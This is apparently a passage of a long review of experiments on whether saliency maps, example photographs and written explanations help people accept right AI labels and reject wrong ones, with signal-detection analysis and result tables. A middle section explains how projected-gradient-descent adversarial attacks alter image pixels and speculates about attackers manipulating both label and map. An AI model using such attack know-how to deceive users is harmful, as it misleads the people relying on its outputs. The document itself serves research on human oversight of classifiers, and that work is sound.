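A good explanation would make people agree more when the AI has good grounds for its answer and less when it does not. *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on how explanations interact with the AI's uncertainty. Each of the 659 online participants saw one handwritten digit with a neural network's prediction and decided which digit it was. Some also saw an explanation, which for one group was a Grad-CAM map. Agreement meant choosing the same digit as the network.

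Cau and colleagues measured uncertainty by running the network repeatedly on the same digit, each time with a random part of the network switched off. They counted the prediction as uncertain if the answers varied a lot. Participants did not see this measure, so they had to infer the network's confidence from the picture and the explanation.

According to Müller, the maps did not improve accuracy. Compared with people who saw no explanation, people with maps agreed more with the network when it was unsure and less when it was sure. This pattern would be worse than a general rise in agreement. A single number for bias can also miss it, because the two opposite shifts can cancel out in the average.

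The pattern does not appear in the dog experiment. The table shows the share of labels that people accepted at each level of confidence, with right and wrong labels weighted equally.

| Shown with the label and score | Score under 30% | Score of 40 to 60% | Score of 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 49% | 71% | 80% |
| Grad-CAM | 48% | 75% | 85% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 56% | 79% | 86% |
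| Classifier-blind map | 45% | 65% | 78% |

Here Grad-CAM was associated with slightly more agreement when the network was confident and no more when it was unsure, while Extremal Perturbation was associated with more agreement at every confidence level. The most likely reason for the difference is that people in the dog experiment could see the confidence score, which changed their acceptance by about 30 points, while no map changed it by more than about 8.

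The digit result also rests on few digits and small groups. Cau and colleagues assigned eight digits to each type of explanation, four with an uncertain prediction and four with a certain one, so the reversal may come partly from the particular digits. There were about 20 participants for each combination of explanation type, the network's certainty and correctness, and how hard the digit was for people. People also know all ten digits, so the task tests how they read messy handwriting more than how they judge unfamiliar categories.

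### Maps that fall in the right place

If people treat a sensible-looking map as a sign that the label is right, better-placed maps should make them agree more often with wrong labels as well as right ones. According to Müller, *Experimental investigation of human acceptance of AI suggestions* (Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) found that well-placed, easily understood heatmaps could lead people to agree with the AI whether or not it was correct.

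In signal detection terms, that is a change in bias. It fits a mechanism Müller describes in the wider research, in which people tend to infer that the AI is correct when a map highlights an informative area.

A change in bias could also explain why maps made doctors more accurate on diseased eyes and less accurate on healthy ones. The doctors may have become more likely to say "disease" without getting better or worse at telling the two apart.

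But placement does not always matter this much. Müller found that map quality had little effect on performance in most of the studies that varied it. Müller also mentions a possible trade-off, in which the explanations people find easiest to use are the most likely to make them repeat the AI's errors.

### Visual puzzles and written arguments in 2026

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports responses to right and wrong AI advice separately. In the study, 100 science and engineering students each received ten difficult visual puzzles. Each puzzle showed a three-by-three grid of shapes with one panel missing, and students chose the missing one from eight options. The AI's answer was right on six of the ten puzzles.

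The study had five groups of 20. One worked without AI, and one saw only the AI's answer. The other three saw the answer with either an explanation written by a language model, a heatmap, or the AI's probabilities for all eight options. The heatmaps came from occlusion, a method that covers one small square of the picture at a time and records how much the AI's score for its answer changes.

Cohen and colleagues measured agreement, which is how often people chose the AI's answer when it was right, and recovery, which is how often people found the correct answer when the AI was wrong. Recovery requires more than rejecting a wrong label, because a person who distrusts the AI's panel still has to pick the correct one from the other seven. These rates therefore cannot be converted into $d'$ and $c$.

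People scored 24.6% on their own, 53.5% with the AI's answer, and 55.0% when the heatmap was added. All the groups with AI help, including the heatmap group, agreed with right answers much more often than they recovered from wrong ones. The table gives the rates for the other two kinds of help and results from a second experiment, in which 80 students answered verbal reasoning questions from a law school admission test.

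| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Agreement when right | Recovery when wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Verbal questions | nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Verbal questions | written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Verbal questions | probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

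On the visual puzzles, people with written explanations and people with probabilities differed by only 3.5 points in accuracy, but by 21 points in recovery. The written explanations seem to have made people agree with the AI more often and catch fewer of its errors.

Cohen and colleagues say that the differences in agreement and recovery between the kinds of help on the visual puzzles were not statistically significant. The groups also worked on different puzzles. The researchers chose ten for each group so that the AI would be right on six. The AI's answers came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the written-explanation group and from DCNet, a network trained on these puzzles, in the heatmap and probability groups. If the puzzles Claude got wrong were harder for people than the ones DCNet got wrong, recovery in the written-explanation group would have been lower for that reason alone.

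An earlier experiment in the same work avoids this problem because the same 27 people answered each puzzle three times, first on their own, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing either a written explanation or a heatmap. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after the explanation or heatmap. Their confidence rose only after this last step, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

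Cohen and colleagues examined 206 cases in which a person first disagreed with the AI. When the AI was wrong, people were correct 33.67% of the time before and after seeing the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.81% to 62.04%. So the explanations made people more confident but no more likely to agree with the AI. The sample is small, and the figures combine heatmaps with written explanations. The order may also matter, because people who have already answered twice may be less willing to change their minds than people who see the AI's answer and the heatmap together, as in the dog experiment.

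On the verbal questions, written explanations raised both agreement and recovery, so people used more of the AI's right answers and overcame more of its wrong ones. Better judgment would produce this pattern, whereas readier agreement alone would have lowered recovery. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal questions. The language model had also written a sentence or two about each of the four possible answers, which gave people reasons to compare. A heatmap of a bird gives no such information about the species the classifier did not choose.

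## What happens with adversarial images

The sensitivity and bias figures exclude the 150 adversarial images in each collection, which make up a third of the test. For dogs, these images account for about two thirds of the drop in accuracy with Extremal Perturbation maps. Compared with people who saw no map, people who saw these maps scored 2.6 percentage points lower on unaltered dog images and 9.8 points lower on adversarial ones.

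The AI's labels for adversarial images are all wrong, so someone who rejected every label would score 100% on them. A high score can therefore come from recognizing wrong labels or from simply rejecting them all.

### Changing the pixels to change the label

Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the true label a low probability. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. Nguyen and colleagues used a common attack of this kind, projected gradient descent, which repeats one small step many times:

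$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the picture after $t$ steps, $y$ the true label, $L$ the loss and $\alpha$ the step size. The gradient shows whether raising each colour value in the picture would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves by the same amount. $\Pi_\epsilon$ then limits each value's total change from the original picture to at most $\epsilon$.

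Nguyen and colleagues set $\epsilon$ at 16/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a value of 100 could end up anywhere between 84 and 116. They ran 40 steps with a step size of 1/30, presumably a thirtieth of the bound, so 30 steps in one direction would take a value to its limit. Each change has little effect on its own, but a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, and the attack pushes nearly all of them in whichever direction most increases the network's error.

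Saving a picture as a JPEG discards fine detail, and this was enough for the network to label most of the weakly attacked pictures correctly again. The researchers therefore used a stronger attack and kept only pictures that the network still mislabelled in the JPEG version people would see. They assumed that any remaining traces of the attack were too small to affect people's decisions, but did not test this.

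Participants saw adversarial and unaltered pictures in random order and did not know which were which. Like the natural errors, the adversarial images were split evenly into easy, medium and hard. One was a bee eater that the network labelled a "lorikeet" with a confidence score of only 20%.

Nguyen and colleagues assume that AI alone would score 0% on adversarial images. That is too low for the threshold rule if the three sets used the same confidence ranges as the natural errors. A rule that rejects every label with confidence below 50% would catch all the easy images and some of the medium ones, so it would score at least 33%. But a real attacker would probably aim for high confidence, in which case 0% is realistic.

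### Rejection rates on dogs and everyday objects

The adversarial rates below come from subtracting each group's correct answers on unaltered photographs from its total correct answers. For example, people who saw only the label and score answered 648 of 1,050 dog questions correctly. Their published accuracy on unaltered dogs corresponds to 406 correct answers out of 696, which leaves 242 out of 354 for the adversarial dogs. For nearest neighbours on ImageNet, the same subtraction gives 75.07%, which matches the figure in the published text.

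| Shown with the label and score | Dogs, natural errors rejected | Dogs, adversarial labels rejected | ImageNet, natural errors rejected | ImageNet, adversarial labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 41.71% | 68.36% | 60.80% | 71.00% |
| Grad-CAM | 39.47% | 64.77% | 59.38% | 69.93% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 32.48% | 58.58% | 60.31% | 74.77% |
| Classifier-blind map | 46.18% | 67.19% | 60.42% | 71.68% |
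| Nearest neighbours | 33.01% | 58.17% | 63.33% | 75.07% |

No saliency map made a clear difference on adversarial ImageNet images. The largest gain, about 4 points with Extremal Perturbation, is roughly one standard error. On adversarial dog images, people rejected the most labels when they saw no explanation. Extremal Perturbation and nearest neighbours each lowered the rejection rate by about 10 points, and Grad-CAM lowered it by less than 4.

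Nguyen and colleagues tested only overall accuracy for significance, not the results for adversarial images. If every answer were independent, the 9.8-point drop with Extremal Perturbation would have a standard error of 3.7 points and a p-value of about 0.01. But each person judged about ten adversarial dogs, and people differ in how readily they say yes. If these differences explained a tenth of the variation in answers, the standard error would be about 5.1 points and the drop would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance. The drop with Grad-CAM would be only about one standard error even if all the answers were independent.

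The drop with Extremal Perturbation is also nearly the same for natural errors, at 9.2 points. So the map seems to have made people accept more wrong labels whether or not anyone had tampered with the photograph. This fits a general tendency to agree with the AI better than it fits a special weakness for adversarial images.

### Why the maps gave no warning

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the result to heatmaps that highlighted broad areas of the dog's body without singling out a feature that could decide the breed. They think this led people to trust the label. When the attack made the AI label a cocker spaniel as a "Bedlington terrier", both Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation highlighted the belly. When it made the AI label a collie as a "Shetland sheepdog", both highlighted the face.

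A saliency map is unlikely to reveal this kind of attack, because the changes are spread over the whole picture and there is no single altered spot to mark. The map highlights the areas that supported the false breed, usually somewhere on the dog.

However, the examples do not test the explanation. The researchers chose them from pictures that people without an explanation had judged correctly and people with Grad-CAM, Extremal Perturbation or nearest neighbours had misjudged. Only about two people saw each picture with each explanation, so some pictures would fit that pattern by chance.

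The differences between maps are also hard to explain on this account. Grad-CAM and the classifier-blind map lowered rejection less than Extremal Perturbation, which marks smaller areas. If broad, uninformative heat were enough to persuade people, both should have lowered it at least as much.

On ImageNet, the maps for adversarial images also tended to mark parts of the main object, such as parts of a barracouta that the network labeled "tench". Nguyen and colleagues again describe the maps as compelling, but people who saw them rejected about as many labels as people who did not.

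Knowing how the maps work does not seem to help much either, though the evidence comes from a very small sample. Nguyen and colleagues gave a smaller version of the ImageNet test to 11 machine learning researchers, five of whom used Grad-CAM. Those five rejected 32 of 46 adversarial labels (69.57%), almost the same rate as laypeople with Grad-CAM (69.93%).

The attack in these experiments targeted only the label. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which tiny changes to an image radically altered its gradient-based map, and note that none of it studied the people who use the maps. An attacker who controlled both the label and the map might highlight whichever parts of the image looked most convincing, which could make the wrong label much harder for people to reject.

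### Why adversarial labels were easier to reject

In every group, people rejected adversarial dog labels at least 21 percentage points more often than natural errors. This conflicts with Nguyen and colleagues' description of adversarial dogs as the hardest task. People without a map rejected 68% of the adversarial labels, about the same share as for natural errors with a confidence score under 30%. The researchers do not explain this gap.

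The most likely explanation is that a natural error is related to what the photograph shows. If a network mistakes an unaltered Eskimo dog for a malamute, the dog probably looks like a malamute, and whatever misled the network can mislead a person too. An attack, by contrast, can start from a photograph of a typical collie, and the altered picture still shows one. A layperson who compares it with three photographs of another breed has a fair chance of seeing the difference.

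Image selection may also have contributed. The researchers screened out non-dog labels among the unaltered dogs but describe no such check on the labels the attacks produced. If some altered dogs were labelled as something other than a dog, people would have rejected those labels at once.

Another possible reason is the screening. In the dog experiment, the five screening pictures with wrong labels were adversarial images made with the same kind of attack. Participants' answers counted only if they got at least eight of the ten screening questions right, which meant rejecting at least three of those five labels. This favoured people who were good at spotting wrong labels on altered pictures of dogs, or at least willing to reject them.

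Finally, some people may have noticed that the images had been altered. Changing every colour value by up to 16 levels can leave visible grain, especially on smooth areas such as a plain wall, and a strange-looking picture could make people more suspicious of its label.

### When agreement counts as a benefit

An earlier experiment treated greater agreement with adversarial labels as a good result. Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk pictures that a 101-layer network had mislabelled and asked whether the predicted label was "relevant" to the picture. Five people judged each picture, and a label counted as accepted if at least four said yes.

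The researchers started with unaltered ImageNet photographs. The network's error rate fell from 22.69% to 9.47% when any label that people accepted was counted as correct, so people had accepted about 58% of the labels counted as errors under ImageNet's labels. Many of those accepted labels were reasonable. ImageNet gives each photograph one official label even if it shows several things, so a network that answers "wing" for a picture of an airliner is marked wrong.

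Stock and Cisse then attacked pictures from 20 categories, using up to ten steps of 0.001. If colour values ran from 0 to 1, this allowed a change of at most 1% of the range, compared with about 6% in the dog experiment. The attack cut the network's accuracy from 77.31% to 7.96%. When people saw the whole altered picture, they accepted 22.01% of the adversarial labels, far below the 58% for natural errors. The gap was in the same direction as the one for dogs, though the two sets of pictures covered different categories.

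In another round three days later, people saw only eight segments of each picture instead of the whole. These were the segments that LIME, an explanation method, estimated to raise the score for the label most. LIME makes this estimate by hiding different combinations of segments. Acceptance rose to 30.80%.

Stock and Cisse say that in most cases, the explanation had one of two effects on the labels that people accepted only in this second round:

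- It could reveal an object that was really there. In one picture, the segments brought out a tripod that people had apparently overlooked.
- It could remove the context that showed the label was wrong. In their "torch" and "honeycomb" examples, the label looked wrong on the whole picture but became plausible when only fragments were visible.

They conclude that explanations reduced the harm of adversarial errors in all these cases. This is fair for the tripod, because a person who looked carefully would agree that one is there, even though the official label names something else in the picture. For the torch and the honeycomb, the explanation led people to share the network's mistake, and it is hard to see how that reduced the harm.

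A second label is defensible if someone who knows the category would accept it after seeing the whole photograph. Some cases are still arguable. For example, the network called a jeep in one of the attacked pictures an "ambulance", and the explanation included a red cross that really was in the photograph. There is much less room for argument when a photograph shows one dog, because a purebred collie is not also a Shetland sheepdog. Accepting that label is a mistake even if the highlighted face looks convincing.

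Some official labels in the later ImageNet experiment were also debatable. Nguyen and colleagues found debatable labels on about 63% of the medium-difficulty photographs that the network had mislabelled and people shown nearest neighbours misjudged. One shows a spider in its web, but only "spider web" counts as correct. Some of the acceptances counted as wrong were therefore reasonable. This is less of a problem for adversarial labels, which usually fit the picture less well.

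The experiment by Stock and Cisse also provides little evidence about ordinary saliency maps. A Grad-CAM overlay leaves the whole dog visible, but people who saw only eight segments of the image missed much of the evidence against the label. They may have accepted the label more often because the explanation hid that evidence.

### Predicting the AI's mistakes

Saliency maps look much more helpful when people have to predict the classifier's answer. Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, tested 160 people on natural adversarial images, which are unaltered photographs that a 50-layer network confidently mislabelled but a person would not. The test also included ordinary ImageNet photographs, some of which the network had labelled correctly and some incorrectly.

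For each photograph, participants chose which of two labels the network had given. When the network was wrong, the options were its label and the true one, such as "breastplate" and "accordion" for a photograph of an accordion. When the network was right, the other option was the category it was most likely to confuse with the true one. Forty people had no help, forty saw saliency maps, forty saw example photographs from both categories, and forty saw maps and examples.

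Folke and colleagues report the results as log-odds. Converted to percentages for a typical person and category, the rates of correct predictions are approximately:

| Photographs | No help | Maps | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural adversarial, AI wrong | 26% | 49% | 35% | 47% |
| Ordinary, AI wrong | 27% | 44% | 32% | 39% |
| Ordinary, AI right | 97% | 95% | 88% | 88% |

Without help, people expected the network to give the correct label about three times in four, even when it was wrong. Saliency maps almost doubled their success at predicting the network's label on natural adversarial images, and lowered it by only a couple of points when the network was right. According to the text, maps helped about four times as much as examples on natural adversarial images, but the published coefficients (1.01 for maps and 0.46 for examples) indicate that they helped only a little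 more than twice as much.

People with maps did about as well on natural adversarial images as they would have by guessing, which would give 50%. The maps made them less likely to assume that the network had classified an image as they did, but did not let them reliably tell when it was wrong. Folke and colleagues suggest that maps helped more with natural adversarial images than with ordinary errors because the network tends to rely on strange features in the adversarial images, which a map can show. In the altered dog pictures, the maps usually highlighted the dog, so people had no such clue.

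As in the other prediction experiments, people had to guess the network's label, not judge whether a given label was correct. Anyone who recognises an accordion can immediately reject "breastplate", but it is much harder to predict that the network will give that label, and a map helps with the prediction. A layperson looking at a collie labelled "Shetland sheepdog" already has the network's label and needs to know whether it is correct.

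Folke and colleagues call the ability to predict such errors an essential prerequisite for human oversight. That is reasonable when someone has to decide in advance which photographs to leave to a classifier, but less convincing when a person can see both the photograph and the label, because they can reject a wrong label without having predicted it.

### Guessing the machine's label without an explanation

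People can sometimes work out which label a network gave an adversarial image without seeing a saliency map. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) asked people to "think like a machine" and pick the network's label. Many of the pictures were "fooling" images, which are abstract patterns that a network classifies as familiar objects. In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 of these patterns and chose between the network's label and a random one for each. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

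The random labels may have made the task too easy, since an orange-yellow blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel. In the next experiment, the alternative was the network's second choice, such as "pretzel" for the bagel blob. Even so, 91% of people picked the network's first choice more often than chance, and people as a group favoured it for 71% of the pictures.

The experiment most similar to the one with altered dogs used 100 handwritten digits, changed so that a network misread them. People still saw the original digit, so Zhou and Firestone asked them which other digit the network might have mistaken it for. About 89% of people chose the network's answer more often than chance. The changes were easier to see than those made to the dogs, because the attack could alter up to 14% of the pixels and often covered important parts of the digit.

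Someone in this experiment could correctly recognize a 4 and also correctly guess that the machine had labeled it a 7. A correct guess therefore doesn't show whether they would have accepted the machine's answer.

The results suggest that an adversarial label can have some visible connection to the picture, at least for these kinds of images. When people see the label first and look for signs of it, they may find some, and a heatmap could encourage them by showing where to look. This might partly explain why people accepted more wrong labels with Extremal Perturbation, but neither study tested it.

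Choosing between labels also makes people pick the best match even if none is good. *Adversarial Analysis of Zhou Firestone render* (2019) makes this objection to a related experiment, in which people matched patterns resembling television static to categories such as "robin". Picking the pattern that looks most like the examples does not show that a person processes it as the network does, or would call it a robin if free to say no.

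### Maps from networks trained to resist attacks

Another approach is adversarial training, which makes the network harder to fool by training it on attacked pictures as well as, or instead of, ordinary ones. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found that this concentrates saliency maps on fewer pixels but can also make them less stable, so that a map changes noticeably even when the network's output barely does. To counter the instability, they added a step that slightly blurs the network's internal feature maps during training.

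In a study with 65 people, participants rated the maps from these smoothed networks as more sufficient and more trustworthy. These ratings don't measure how accurately people judged labels. A map that looks more trustworthy could help people accept correct labels, but it could also make wrong labels more convincing.

The training also changes which errors people would face. These are the accuracy figures from Bhusal and colleagues for two sets of everyday pictures:

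| Pictures | Network | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy on attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary training | 90.9% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial training with smoothing | 80.8% | 53.9% |
| ImageNette | ordinary training | 96.3% | 1.6% |
| ImageNette | adversarial training with smoothing | 66.6% | 13.5% |

On ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, the more resistant network mislabelled a third of the unaltered pictures, while the ordinary one mislabelled fewer than 4%. If the same happened with dog breeds, laypeople would see fewer successful attacks but many more natural errors, which people in the dog experiment caught much less often than they caught the attacks.

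## Whether unfamiliarity with the categories is the cause

The usual explanation of the dog results is that people who do not know the breeds rely on the AI, and the saliency map makes them more likely to accept its label. Müller offers this only as a guess: "Presumably, when participants did not know the presented objects", the maps nudged them to agree even with wrong predictions.

Müller had little research to base the guess on, since only one of the 68 studies in the review examined how much participants knew about the subject. In that study, more expert radiologists diagnosed bone fractures better with detailed maps than with coarse ones, while less expert radiologists did better with ordinary heatmaps than with maps coloured to show whether a fracture was present. These results help in choosing a map, but they do not show whether less expert radiologists accept more wrong answers.

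Nguyen and colleagues also mention missing knowledge, but they use it to explain why people judging dogs did worse than the AI alone. Missing knowledge could easily explain low scores in every group, including the one without a map, but it is harder to show that it explains why a map lowered scores further.

### The contrast with everyday objects

The main evidence that unfamiliarity is the cause is that Extremal Perturbation maps lowered average accuracy by 5.0 points on dogs but raised it by 1.4 points on ImageNet. People said they knew the category in 79% of the ImageNet questions but only 43% of the dog questions.

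The two effects differ by about 6.5 points. The standard error of that difference, based on the published standard deviations, is about 3.3, so the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. For Grad-CAM, the difference is only 1.3 points.

Signal detection theory suggests how the same map could matter more on dogs. Suppose a map gives people a small extra reason to accept any label, multiplying the odds they assign to its being right by $e^{\lambda}$. If they weigh this sensibly against what they see in the photograph, their threshold for accepting moves by

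$$\Delta c = -\frac{\lambda}{d'}$$

The same nudge $\lambda$ moves the threshold further when a person's sensitivity $d'$ is lower. On unaltered dogs, the threshold moved by 0.19 with Extremal Perturbation, and $d'$ was 0.47 without a map. That makes $\lambda$ about 0.09, so the map would only have had to raise the odds by about 9%. On ImageNet, where $d'$ was 1.34, the same nudge would move the threshold by 0.07 and raise acceptance of wrong labels from 39% to about 42%. The actual figure was 40%, but about 300 answers per group are too few to distinguish such a small nudge from none.

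This fits the explanation, but $d'$ does not show why people find the labels hard to judge. It would be low if they had never learned the breeds, but also if the breeds looked so similar that even people who knew them often confused them.

### Other differences between the two sets of photographs

The dog and ImageNet experiments differ in more than how familiar their categories are. Dog breeds look more like one another than most ImageNet categories do, and the wrong labels in the dog experiment were probably closer to the right ones, since every natural error named another breed. Nguyen and colleagues also noticed that the nearest neighbours for a wrong label often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, as with a mountain dog and a Gordon setter. Someone who had seen both breeds before might still confuse them.

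The participants also differed. Screening was stricter in the ImageNet experiment, so its groups may have included more careful people, who might have been harder to sway with a saliency map.

The ImageNet photographs probably also included some dogs, about one in eight if the random sample matched the full collection. The contrast between the experiments would then be slightly weaker than one between dogs and everyday objects alone.

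### Breeds that people said they knew

Nguyen and colleagues also checked the effect of knowledge within each experiment by asking people before each question whether they knew the category. The table shows accuracy on all images, including adversarial ones.

| Shown with the label and score | Dogs, known | Dogs, unknown | ImageNet, known | ImageNet, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 61.88% | 61.59% | 73.07% | 69.89% |
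| Grad-CAM | 60.78% | 60.32% | 72.69% | 72.22% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 55.39% | 57.38% | 74.11% | 73.01% |
| Classifier-blind map | 60.52% | 62.73% | 73.37% | 66.99% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.35% | 57.75% | 76.46% | 74.32% |

Compared with no map, Extremal Perturbation lowered accuracy by 6.5 points on breeds people said they knew and by 4.2 points on breeds they said they did not. If unfamiliarity were the cause, the drop should be larger on the unfamiliar breeds. But the difference between the two drops has a standard error of at least 4.6 points, so the map could still lower accuracy noticeably more on unfamiliar breeds.

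On ImageNet categories that people said they did not know, accuracy was 3 points higher with Extremal Perturbation than without a map. This also fits the explanation poorly, though each accuracy figure is based on only about 200 answers.

Averaged over all five groups, people scored 71% on ImageNet categories they said they did not know and 59% on breeds they said they knew. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the similarity of the breeds mattered more than unfamiliarity.

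There is good reason to doubt people's answers about which breeds they knew. People without a map did only 0.3 points better on breeds they said they knew, and real knowledge should help more than that. Many who said yes may have recognised the name "malamute" without being able to tell a malamute from a husky. Everyone also saw a definition and three photographs of the breed, so those who said no had some of the same knowledge. People were presumably asked about the breed in the label, but rejecting a wrong label can depend just as much on knowing the true breed.

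The table also combines results for right and wrong labels, although the unfamiliarity explanation is about accepting wrong ones. A familiar name might make people more likely to accept a label, which would lower their accuracy in a test where two thirds of the labels were wrong. This could hide a real benefit of knowing the categories. Nguyen and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers may be able to analyze right and wrong labels separately.

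People shown Extremal Perturbation said they knew the breed in 36% of questions, compared with 39% for people shown nearest neighbours, 42% for people shown no map and 51% for people shown Grad-CAM. The first two groups were also the two with significantly lower accuracy. This is probably chance, since the groups were small. But if those people really knew fewer breeds, the explanations did not cause all of their lower accuracy.

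Nguyen and colleagues put the effect of prior knowledge on accuracy at about 1 to 6%. That roughly fits the ImageNet results, but on dogs the effect ranged from a gain of half a percentage point to a loss of two.

### Bird experts and beginners

Testing what people know is more convincing than asking them how much they know. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, gave 136 people a short bird identification test and used the scores to divide them into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. Each person then named the birds in 12 CUB photographs, first alone and again after seeing an AI's label and an explanation. The AI was right on six of the 12.

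The explanations were sentences or photographs rather than saliency maps. Some people read a sentence describing the bird, for example as having a yellow belly and a grey head. Others saw the three training photographs that were most similar according to the network's features. Half of the explanations were faulty, both for right labels and for wrong ones. A faulty sentence misdescribed the species in the label, and a faulty set of photographs included at least two of other species.

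| Participants | Explanation | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | sentence | 6% | 46% |
| Non-experts | photographs | 8% | 43% |
| Experts | sentence | 48% | 57% |
| Experts | photographs | 46% | 55% |

Non-experts scored 49% when the explanation fitted the label, close to the 50% they would have scored by copying the AI every time. Their accuracy fell to 43% with faulty sentences and 37% with faulty photographs, because they rejected more of the AI's right answers. When they had answered wrongly on their own and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 26 percentage points less often if the photographs were faulty. For sentences, the difference was 3 points and not statistically significant.

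Experts kept their own correct answers against wrong advice more often than non-experts did, but a convincing explanation could sway them too. Experts who had first named the bird correctly kept their answer only 29% of the time when all three photographs showed the species named in the wrong label, compared with 57% when the photographs were faulty. This is good evidence that unfamiliarity is not the only reason people accept wrong labels, at least when the explanation consists of photographs.

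Morrison and colleagues also varied how assertive the explanations sounded, using words such as "definitely" in some and "might be" in others. The wording had no significant effect on whether people followed right advice or resisted wrong advice.

The experiment supports the idea that people who do not know the birds rely heavily on the AI. It cannot show that explanations make them rely on it more, because no group saw the AI's label without an explanation. It also provides little evidence on whether beginners give up correct answers, since non-experts working alone named only 46 of 636 birds correctly. Experts and non-experts may also have differed in other ways, such as how much they cared about identifying the birds correctly.

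### Whether people expect the AI to share their difficulties

Familiarity may also affect when people expect the AI to be wrong. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, showed people ImageNet photographs and asked which of two labels a ResNet-50 network had given each one. People who saw no explanation correctly predicted the network's label 85% of the time when the label was right but only 33% when it was wrong. Yang and colleagues call this belief projection, meaning that people expect the AI to classify a picture as they would.

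Another group saw saliency maps and helpful example photographs. They predicted 44% of the network's errors, but accuracy on its right answers fell from 85% to 79%.

Belief projection should depend on how hard people find a picture. Yang and colleagues give the example of telling a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier. Someone who knows dogs finds this easy and expects the AI to get it right too, while someone who doesn't know dogs is more willing to believe that the AI made a mistake.

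To test whether unfamiliarity was the cause, Yang and colleagues measured familiarity by asking seven other people which pairs of categories they could match to the right names. Saliency maps helped people predict errors on familiar categories, while example photographs helped them predict right answers on unfamiliar ones. Yang and colleagues argue that people need to know a category to judge whether the marked features make sense. Most people know what barns and flagpoles look like, so if the map for a photo of a barn marks the weathervane more strongly than the building, they can suspect that the network labeled it "flagpole".

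Unfamiliarity would explain why maps fail to help with dog breeds, but not why they would do harm. If people project their own difficulty onto the AI, they should be more suspicious of its labels for unfamiliar breeds. The dog experiment shows no sign of this suspicion. Without a map, people accepted 67% of the labels on unaltered dogs and 62% on unaltered ImageNet photographs, although half the labels were right in both cases.

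Yang and colleagues also never asked people to judge whether a label was correct. Nguyen and colleagues did, and no saliency map helped participants reject more of the AI's wrong labels on natural (non-adversarial) ImageNet images, even though the participants said they knew most of the categories.

### What users of a bird app wanted

Outside an experiment, people who do not know a bird can look for more information. In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. Seven knew little about birds, six a moderate amount and seven a lot. Users can add their location and the season, and Merlin lists likely species with example photographs and sounds, so they can compare several candidates rather than having to accept or reject a single label.

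The researchers had no access to Merlin's models, so they showed users mock-ups of four kinds of explanation: heatmaps, example photographs, concepts and prototypes. Users preferred concepts and prototypes, which explain a prediction in terms of the bird's parts, because these seemed closest to how people identify birds and explain their reasoning.

Everyone wanted practical information for getting better results from the app. They planned to use explanations to decide when to trust it, to supply better photographs and recordings, and to give the developers feedback. They also wanted to learn to identify birds without the app, which would make the species more familiar over time. The dog experiment gave people little chance to learn this way because most questions came without feedback.

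The interviews show what people wanted, but they didn't test whether any of these explanations would have helped people catch errors. The researchers recruited partly through birding and conservation groups, so participants were probably more interested in learning about birds than paid online workers would be.

### An experiment that could settle the question

To test whether unfamiliarity is the cause, researchers could teach a random half of the participants the dog breeds in the test, using named photographs and feedback but no maps. The other half would spend the same time learning breeds that do not appear in the test, so that both groups had equal practice at looking closely at dogs. Everyone would then judge the same dog photographs, with the same labels and confidence scores. During the test, a random half of each group would see Extremal Perturbation maps and the rest would see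 no map.

Before the test, everyone would name the breeds in a new set of photographs to check that the lesson had worked. Earlier teaching studies suggest that look-alikes take time to learn, so the experiment should probably cover only a few pairs of breeds.

The main result would be how much the map increased acceptance of wrong labels in each half of the participants. If unfamiliarity is the cause, the increase should be much smaller among those who had learned the breeds. If the increase were just as large among them, the cause would more likely be something about the map or the way people respond to advice.

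The experiment would need to be much larger than the original, which had 30 to 35 people in each group. Suppose the map made people who had not learned the breeds accept wrong labels 9 percentage points more often, and had no effect on people who had learned them. If each person judged 30 wrong labels, and differences between people explained a tenth of the variation in answers, the researchers would need about 115 people in each of the four groups for an 80% chance of detecting this difference in the map's effect. If learning the breeds only halved the map's effect, they would need about four times as many.

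## Whether other explanations avoid wrong agreement

An Extremal Perturbation map and a photograph of a similar dog are both evidence for the label the classifier chose, and neither gives any information about the breeds it did not choose. If people accept wrong labels because the evidence is one-sided, replacing the map with examples or a list of features will not stop them. But if they accept wrong labels because the map is vague, they should do better with something they can compare with the photograph being classified.

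### Nearest neighbours on dogs and everyday objects

In both of their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues gave one group three nearest neighbours instead of a map.

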